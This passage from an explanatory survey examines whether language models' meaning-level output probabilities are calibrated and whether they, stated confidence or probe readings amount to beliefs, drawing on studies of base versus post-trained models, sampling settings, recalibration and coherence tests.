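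They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind, with a multiplier that depends only on the confidence, can lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which these corrections can barely lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model. Both results hold for any way of grouping the answers.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture, because it assumes that a base model has already made every improvement it could easily learn. That assumption is weaker than assuming the model has reached the lowest possible loss, and an earlier theorem supports a similar one. The theorem shows that if small networks can represent a family of corrections, training slightly larger networks to their lowest loss leaves almost nothing to gain from that family. Nobody has proved the assumption for language models as developers train them in practice.

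The correction also has to be easy to learn, and this is less obvious because the model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely, it has to lower the probability of "The" at the first step, by an amount that depends on how often an answer beginning with "The" turns out to be Paris. The adjusted probability of a token $v$ is

$$\tilde p(v) \propto p(v)\,(1 - g_v + r\,g_v)$$

where $r$ is the multiplier, .64 in the case above, and $g_v$ is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if the model writes $v$ next. A token that always leads to the top class gets the full multiplier, and one that never does gets none of it.

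Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities given the values of $g$ and the initial confidence, so the correction is easy to represent. They conjecture that it is then also easy to learn, and simplify the condition further by considering only what the model can predict before generating its first token.

The conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key, because the model only has to predict its own answers, not the correct ones. The condition should hold when the model answers simple questions directly, but fail when it has to work through a problem, because it can't predict its conclusion before doing the work. The argument doesn't apply to models trained on preferences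 or rewards, because that training minimizes a different loss from pretraining.

Even where the theory applies, it predicts calibration only for the top class. Calibrating the whole distribution would take far more corrections than training could find, so even if the model's .80 for Paris is reliable, its .05 for Nice may not be. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data and that the right answer is the one the data would give. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed so that common misconceptions lead to wrong answers.

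### Testing the theory

They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the semantic confidence.

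| Model | Style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on harder problems |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies found that calibration improves with size on multiple-choice questions, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters. Asking for a full sentence instead of a single word also made little difference to calibration. This fits the theory, because rewording an answer doesn't make its meaning harder to predict.

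Base models that reason are underconfident because their most common answer can be right even when many of their reasoning texts go wrong. Suppose 60% of the reasoning texts for a problem reach the right answer, and the rest make assorted mistakes. The most common answer is then right, but the model's confidence in it is only .60. If this happens on most problems, the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time, while the average confidence is far lower. A confidence of .60 is still correct for a user who sees one reply drawn at random, and is too low only for someone who takes the most common of many answers.

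Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training: the base model, a version with *supervised fine-tuning*, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example responses, using the same loss as pretraining. DPO trains a model to favour the responses people preferred over those they rejected. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were much better.

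*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format itself might have caused the miscalibration, since researchers had tested post-trained models only in that format. In the Mistral comparison, both post-trained versions used a chat format, but only the DPO version was badly calibrated, so the format alone can't explain the miscalibration, at least for this model.

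The most direct test of the theory used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model without changing the original weights. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, the researchers trained an add-on to read a GSM8K question and immediately give the answer that the original model would have reached. They measured how far the add-on's predictions were from the original model's distribution of answers. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well.

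This evidence is limited because it comes from only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one set of questions. Most of the poorly predicted and poorly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so something else about reasoning could have caused both problems. But the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, also did poorly on both measures when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. That case supports the theory more specifically, since an effect of reasoning can't explain it.

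### Why rewards make models overconfident

Suppose that, on questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, the ordinary training loss is lowest at $q=.60$. A reward of 1 for each right answer has an expected value of

$$.60q + .40(1-q) = .40 + .20q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The best policy under this reward is always to answer A, and its semantic confidence is then 1 although it is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest expected reward can indeed concentrate most of the probability on single outputs.

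Current reasoning models go through a lot of this training, usually on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training makes models far too confident in wrong answers. They also argue that adding a calibration term to the same objective isn't a good fix, because the changes that increase accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error.

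### Does it hold for long scientific answers?

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about post-trained models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 post-trained models, some of which reason before answering, to questions ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The average response length was 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic set and rose to 2,403 on GPQA. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and scored each response by how many of the other nine reached the same answer.

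This agreement score tracked accuracy across model families and subjects. The other methods did poorly. Models asked to state their confidence nearly always gave high numbers, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying confidence over all the tokens gave long answers a score near zero.

In a separate experiment, which included base models, Müller and colleagues asked for a single answer letter and measured its probability. After post-training, many models put nearly all of the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all of it on one letter, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread it more and were often at least as well calibrated as base models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also tended to consider several options in their reasoning before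 settling on one. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause but couldn't test this. Magistral's result is harder to compare because they had to cut off reasoning that never ended and tell the model to answer.

Müller and colleagues describe their results as extending Nakkiran and colleagues' finding to long reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had also tested reasoning, and found that it often broke calibration. Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues' main summary is the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be perfect even when agreement doesn't equal accuracy. If answers with agreement of .50, .70 and .90 are right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 20 points throughout. They also show calibration plots, which would reveal such a gap, and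 judge them well aligned.

The multiple-choice task may also have been easier. Müller and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, and three of them are always wrong. When all ten responses reject an obviously wrong option, that counts as a confident, correct judgment, but it is little evidence of how the model would choose between the two plausible options. The arithmetic questions don't have this problem.

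The two studies agree that post-training makes the probabilities of individual tokens less reliable, but that agreement among sampled answers is still informative. Whether 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right depends on the model and the task.

### Why temperature and truncation matter

The theory applies to the raw distribution, because the training loss is computed from it. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated, and we ask it many questions on which its answers are distributed as in the running example. The top answer is right 80% of the time. Other sampling settings change the confidence without changing which answer is on top:

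| Sampling setting | Confidence in the top answer | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | .80 | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | .86 | 80% |
| Nucleus truncation at $p=0.8$ | .76 | 80% |
| Top-k truncation with $k=2$ | 1 | 80% |

Someone who tested only the last setting would conclude that the model was badly overconfident, when all of the error came from truncation.

Small samples also exaggerate confidence. If two answers each have a probability of .50, the one sampled more often makes up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of 50 samples. A calibrated model can therefore look overconfident on evenly balanced questions, especially in studies that draw only ten answers.

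Chatbots usually combine post-training with a lowered temperature or truncation. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, tested this combination by drawing 20 answers per prompt from four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at their default settings. The models were miscalibrated on most of the tasks, often severely. This is the most relevant result for people who use such models with default settings, but the experiment can't separate the error due to post-training from the error due to the sampling settings.

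### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

*Recalibration* uses questions with known answers to learn how a model's probabilities should change. In *temperature scaling*, the simplest method, a single number sharpens or flattens all the probabilities. This can correct general overconfidence, but it never changes which answer is on top. *Dirichlet calibration*, which Tomov and colleagues prefer, can treat each class differently:

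$$f(q) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log q + b)$$

Here $q$ lists the probabilities of the classes, and the weights $W$ and $b$ are fitted to the known answers. The method can learn, for example, that a model gives its highest rating too often. Tomov and colleagues then chose the answer with the lowest expected error under the new probabilities. These are their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Task | Before | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
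|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are (average error in points) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Rating the correctness of a response (average error in points) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 78.5% | 78.5% | 88.3% |
| Deciding whether to use a tool (accuracy) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% |

Temperature scaling barely helped because the models' errors differed between classes. When one model rated responses from 0 to 4, the corrected version never gave a 4, because 3 was on average a better rating even for the responses the model had originally rated 4. On MMLU, the model answers by choosing a letter, so part of the large gain there may come from correcting a preference for particular letters.

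Tomov and colleagues also had the models either answer factual questions or abstain, with answering worthwhile if the chance of being right was at least 25%. In one case, an answer had to appear in more than 70% of the samples before its corrected probability reached 25%. On SimpleQA, the correction made three of the four models abstain from every question, and their scores improved.

Dirichlet calibration needs the same set of classes for every question, such as ratings or letters, so it can't be fitted to open questions like naming a country's capital. For those, researchers can estimate how often the most common answer is right at each level of confidence, as in the abstention test.

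Better calibration doesn't necessarily make individual errors easier to pick out, since that depends only on how the scores rank the answers. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, recalibration improved this ranking on some tasks and worsened it on others.

### Training for calibration

Developers can also change the training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares several remedies on four poorly calibrated models trained on human preferences. One is *label smoothing*, which trains the model to give the right class a probability slightly below 100%. Another is a further round of fine-tuning that explicitly targets calibration.

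A common approach for reasoning models is to have the model give a confidence with its answer and to reward accurate confidence as well as right answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, the model writes this confidence as a number in its text. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), sampling this text adds noise to training. The paper proposes CREDO, which computes the confidence directly from the model so that the calibration loss can train it without sampling. CREDO improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming problems. DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, separates the two goals during training. It improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same as with ordinary reward training.

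These methods add a confidence estimate to the answer, so they may leave the distribution over meanings as concentrated as before. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains that distribution directly. Its method samples several answers to each question and rewards the model both for right answers and for agreement in meaning that tracks correctness, so that wrong answers don't gain support just by being repeated.

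Most people who use a deployed model can't retrain it, but they can correct its probabilities using questions with known answers. They can sample several complete replies to each question at the settings they plan to use, group the final answers by meaning, and measure how often answers are right at each level of agreement. That measured accuracy then serves as the corrected probability. The correction applies only to similar questions and the same settings, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the model repeats just as consistently.

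## Do corrected probabilities amount to beliefs?

Suppose every correction has worked, so that the probabilities come from the raw distribution, the sum for "Paris" includes every tokenization and wording, and answers with a probability of .80 are right 80% of the time. A probability of .80 is then a good forecast of whether the answer is right. But it still measures how likely the model is to *say* Paris, which can differ from how strongly the model believes that Paris is the answer, if it believes anything.

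### Saying without believing

A model continuing a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon should give Lyon a probability close to 1 after "The capital of France was now". Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to name Lyon makes this figure more exact, but no more informative about the real France. The same model may answer "Paris" when asked directly what the capital of France is.

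Imitating a common error has the same effect. If 40% of pupils write on a geography test that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts such tests well gives Sydney a probability of .40, even if its internal activations clearly mark Canberra as correct. A direct question doesn't involve a pupil, but a base model still processes it as the opening of some document, and an exam paper continues differently from a joke. The probability therefore depends on both the model's prediction of who is writing and whatever it represents about Australia.

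If a model is asked to choose a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances and follows the instruction, it gives each digit a probability of .10. No digit is the true answer, so these probabilities aren't degrees of belief in anything.

Models also do poorly when told to sample from a given distribution. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Gemini models for random values about a thousand times each, and the results never matched the requested distribution. The models chose numbers such as 7 and 42 too often. When the options were words, reordering the list could change which word they chose most.

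Changing the sampling settings didn't help. Statistical tests rejected every result across temperatures from 0 to 2, nucleus truncation from $p=0.1$ to no truncation, and top-k from 10 to no cutoff. Temperatures of up to 10 also failed and produced many unreadable replies. A higher temperature weakens the preference for 7 but also makes every token that isn't a digit more likely, and truncation can only remove options. These models also usually reason before they answer, so the reasoning may already have determined the digit by the time they print it.

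With reasoning turned off, OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a first-token probability of .69. Its base model gave every digit a probability between .06 and .14, so post-training probably caused most of the bias.

In another test, Gemini models had to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If a model chose evenly, an attack on any server would succeed 75% of the time, but an attacker who learned the models' habits would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. The stronger models could work out that it was best to give each server a probability of .25, but their output probabilities were very different. This is a real example of the difference between reasoning and output probabilities that Wagner and Abend, in their coin argument, said could occur in an ideal model.

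### Four conditions for belief

Philosophers have tried to specify what would justify calling something inside a model a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the supposed beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth.
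- *Coherence*: they roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and they don't change when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading them works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on them, in the way one relies on beliefs, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for internal representations. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings, and Herrmann and Levinstein thought its behavior offered too little other evidence of belief. We can still apply the conditions to meaning-level probabilities to see how closely those probabilities resemble beliefs.

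These probabilities do best on accuracy, at least for base models that answer directly, since those are mostly well calibrated. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined *probes*, small classifiers that other researchers had trained to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probes were over 80% accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the test included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Output probabilities have a similar problem. On trivia questions, the true answer is usually also what a well-informed writer would put, so a model could be well calibrated because it has beliefs about the world or because it predicts what writers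 would say.

### Do the probabilities add up?

Softmax guarantees coherence within one question. It makes the probabilities sum to 1, so if Paris has a probability of .80, all other answers must share the remaining .20. A real test of coherence therefore has to compare answers to separate questions.

Li, He and Li (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For some items, the labels were that one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Separate prompts asked whether each label applied and whether it did *not* apply. For each label, the two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1.

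They took two readings from Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode turned off. For the first-token reading, they added up the probabilities of all forms of "yes" and divided by the total for "yes" and "no", which is close to the credence that Hofweber and colleagues define. For the second, they had the model state its probabilities as numbers. They also tested Jev, the option-scoring model.

| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | "No" to both |
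|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | .293 | .74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated number | .122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | .064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |

Going by its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. For the label "entailment", the average probability was .11 that it applied and .42 that it didn't. These averages suggest at least three candidates for the model's belief that the label applies: .11 from the direct question, .58 from subtracting .42 from 1, and .21 from dividing .11 by the sum of .11 and .42. Rescaling makes the two probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't show which candidate is right.

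Spelling variants and missing probability don't explain the failure. "Yes" and "no" typically had a combined first-token probability of .97, and leaving out the cases where it was below .80 hardly changed the result. The sums were also no closer to 1 when the model was confident.

Part of the failure may come from wording instead of logic. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same here, but Qwen's first-token probabilities for them differed by .106 on average. A failure caused by wording would still count against coherence, which requires the same answer to equivalent wordings. A system can also easily be coherent without any information about which label is correct. Li and colleagues point out that a system passes all their tests if it gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3.

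### Harder tests on stronger models

Stated probabilities have become more coherent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's stated probabilities broke simple rules systematically, in ways that resemble human errors. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of models that break the rule for a claim and its negation. More recently, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven current models nearly always passed simple checks of whether their stated probabilities summed to 1. Potash therefore used a harder rule, known as the law of total probability. It requires the probability of a claim $A$ to equal its average over the possible circumstances $h$, weighted by how likely each one is:

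$$P(A) = \sum_h P(A \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of .70 that a news source is careful, .90 that the source's claim is true if the source is careful, and .50 that the claim is true if the source is careless (these numbers are invented). The claim's overall probability should then be .70 × .90 + .30 × .50 = .78. If the model gives .70 when asked directly for the claim's probability, its probabilities are incoherent.

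Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by less than two percentage points on average. The difference was larger for most other models, especially when the evidence used phrases such as "most sources are careful" and the claim combined several facts.

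To find out whether these gaps came from wording, Potash worded some questions three ways. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove much of the error. Gemini's gaps on particular questions persisted under every wording, so averaging wouldn't help. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had persistent gaps. In these last three models, the persistent gaps were typically equivalent to about 7 to 9 percentage points near an even chance.

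Larger gaps also went with less accurate answers in every model. This is partly automatic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But incoherence is still a sign that an answer may be inaccurate, even when nobody knows the correct one.

All these numbers came from written replies, usually after the model had reasoned. They show that the best models can state nearly coherent probabilities, but not that the same models' output probabilities are coherent.

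### Treating phrases as measurements

In Dixon's medical example, rewording the prompt moved probability between "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" but left their sum at .60. Dixon treats such sums as measurements that still need calibration.

The procedure, called a *semantic map*, begins with a fixed list of states, such as "urgent" and "routine", and a rule that assigns phrases to them. The researcher then fits a formula that converts the grouped phrase probabilities into probabilities of the states, using cases where the correct probabilities are known. New cases show whether the formula works. In Dixon's illustration, the result differs considerably from the sums:

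| State | Phrase probabilities | Sum | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | .45 and .15 | .60 | .51 |
| Routine | .25 | .25 | .48 |
| Insufficient information | .10 | .10 | .01 |
| Other replies | .05 | .05 | |

Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models, using 520 simulated cases per model in which the evidence determined an exact probability for each state. On the 100 cases kept for the final test, the calibrated probabilities were usually close to the exact ones. Calibration raised the correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the true uncertainty from almost zero to .74. The phrase probabilities therefore contained much of the information about uncertainty, but their entropy before calibration didn't reflect it.

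After paraphrases that kept all the information, the calibrated estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Presenting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these rates to 70.8% and 81.3%. This is a failure of coherence, because changing the order doesn't change what the evidence supports. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction at least 95.8% of the time. These presentation tests used only 12 to 24 cases per model.

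Dixon also proves that if mistakes in grouping and scoring the phrases total $e$, and the listed phrases have a combined probability of at least $m$, the rescaled probabilities can be off by a total of at most $2e/m$. With $e=.03$, this limit is .075 when the phrases cover .80 of the probability and .30 when they cover only .20. So when the listed phrases cover little of the probability, the rescaled result can be badly wrong even if each phrase probability is nearly right.

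Dixon doesn't claim that the calibrated number is the model's "true belief", and the method gives no reason to think it is. If a model always gives "urgent" a probability of .90 in cases where the correct figure is .50, calibration would turn the .90 into .50. That .50 would come from the known cases, not from anything the model represents. The semantic map can make an output useful without showing that it expresses a belief.

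The map also has to be fitted and tested again for each application, which counts against uniformity. In the test by Li and colleagues, even the form of the question affected Qwen's probabilities, with a label's probability differing by .131 on average between a yes-or-no question and a choice among all three labels. Rescaling the probabilities from the yes-or-no questions to sum to 1 reduced the difference only to .085.

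### Do the probabilities guide choices?

The use condition raises a different problem because it requires a belief to help determine the output, and an output probability is part of that output. The probability can be evidence of a belief, as a person's answer can, but it can't be the internal state that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for such a state in models' behavior. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 separate outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the strength of the model's belief, could explain all 16.

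For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the model responds to a particular instruction. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the outputs predicted the others well. Given two cases, it usually ranked the model's responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

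The formula also shows why the probability of choosing an action may differ from the belief behind it. If $\alpha=0$, a belief of .60 leads to a "yes" 60% of the time when $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta=10$. More capable models were closer to the second case, because they acted consistently once their belief passed a threshold. A model with sensible beliefs may therefore have extreme output probabilities for its choices, as in the coin argument.

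Stated probabilities were a much better guide. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. These models also mostly responded the same way to equivalent instructions. For example, an instruction to act if the probability exceeds one third should have the same effect as offering a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

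A stated probability could still leave out information that the model uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a 2026 paper, derives a way to check for this. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for many patients but orders tests for only some of them. If the patients it tests are ill more often than the others, its decisions used information missing from the 30%, so the stated number can't be the whole belief behind them. In a similar check, Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' choices usually contained little information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief.

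When a model reasons before answering, it is harder to say which probability represents its belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five reasoning texts about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each text. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the reasoning texts. The average over all possible texts correctly predicts what the model will say, but it may not match the model's belief in any single conversation.

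### Output probabilities, stated confidence and probes

The three main ways to read a model's supposed beliefs are from its output probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and its internal activations. These methods can give different results for the same model.

The best-known case for using output probabilities is Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). To test whether a model has learned that English requires "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", we can compare the probabilities it gives "is" and "are" as the next word, or we can quote the phrase and ask it which word should come next. In the paper's four experiments on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, comparing probabilities did as well as asking or better in nearly all cases. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary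 next-word prediction.

Hu and Levy suggest that the output distribution contains the model's *competence*, or what it knows, while its answers to questions show only its *performance*. This is plausible for grammar and for which words go together, which they tested, because sentence probabilities directly reflect what a model has learned about language. It's less plausible for facts, since a sentence can be likely without being true. The models they tested were also much weaker than current ones at answering questions, including questions about themselves.

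Later comparisons don't consistently favor either output probabilities or stated numbers. In Dixon's study, phrase probabilities gave the correct category for 88.5% of market reports, and the same model's stated numbers did so for 81.5%. But Qwen's stated numbers were more coherent than its first-token probabilities, although they were crude, with 70% of them either .95 or .05.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence simply reports its token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Qwen's stated confidence and token probabilities erred in opposite directions, which doesn't fit the first explanation.

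Probes often do better than both at finding errors. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on activations at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They compared them with a score based on the least likely of these tokens and with P(True). The table shows AUROC:

| Model | Questions | Least likely answer token | P(True) | Probe |
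|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | .75 | .74 | .85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias (resolving pronouns) | .53 | .40 | .92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Mathematics | .71 | .60 | .92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | .79 | .73 | .83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Winobias (resolving pronouns) | .61 | .63 | .93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Mathematics | .89 | .59 | .95 |

The comparison favors the probes, because the researchers trained them on answers marked right or wrong. It also omits meaning-level probabilities, which sum the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

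A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that a model's most probable answer is what it believes. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The probe helped most when the model showed no tendency to give the right answer. On some questions, Mistral gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples and the right one only occasionally, yet the probe could often pick out the right one. On some groups of questions, the probe was 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the usual ways of choosing an answer. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that the output probabilities didn't reflect.

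But these probes do poorly on uniformity. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the output scores unless the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have several separate ways of representing truth. A probe that works only on trivia could be detecting something narrower than belief.

Probabilities estimated with probes can also be incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate the probabilities of single statements and the probability of one statement given another. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of statement pairs satisfied all four coherence constraints. The test made almost no allowance for measurement error, so this result shows only that exact coherence is rare.

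### What the two sides disagree about

Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth on many subjects because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise represent what is true because that helps it predict text.

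This is a good reply to the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that their beliefs can be inferred from output probabilities. If a model uses its knowledge of the real capital to write a pupil's convincing mistake, it believes the right answer but gives a high probability to a wrong one. Aboulalaâ's objection that a token probability isn't a degree of belief would still be correct.

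Smolin and Wilder's results give more support to those who attribute beliefs to models, particularly under *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. The most capable models come close to this standard on the decisions tested. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. More predictions of the same kind wouldn't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether successful prediction is enough for belief.

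The case for treating output probabilities as evidence of belief is strongest for base models, which have no training in reporting their confidence and whose answers to direct questions are often well calibrated. For the strongest post-trained models, a number stated after reasoning is now a better-supported measure of belief, because researchers have shown that it is nearly coherent and predicts the models' choices. Nobody has yet shown both for the same models' meaning-level probabilities.
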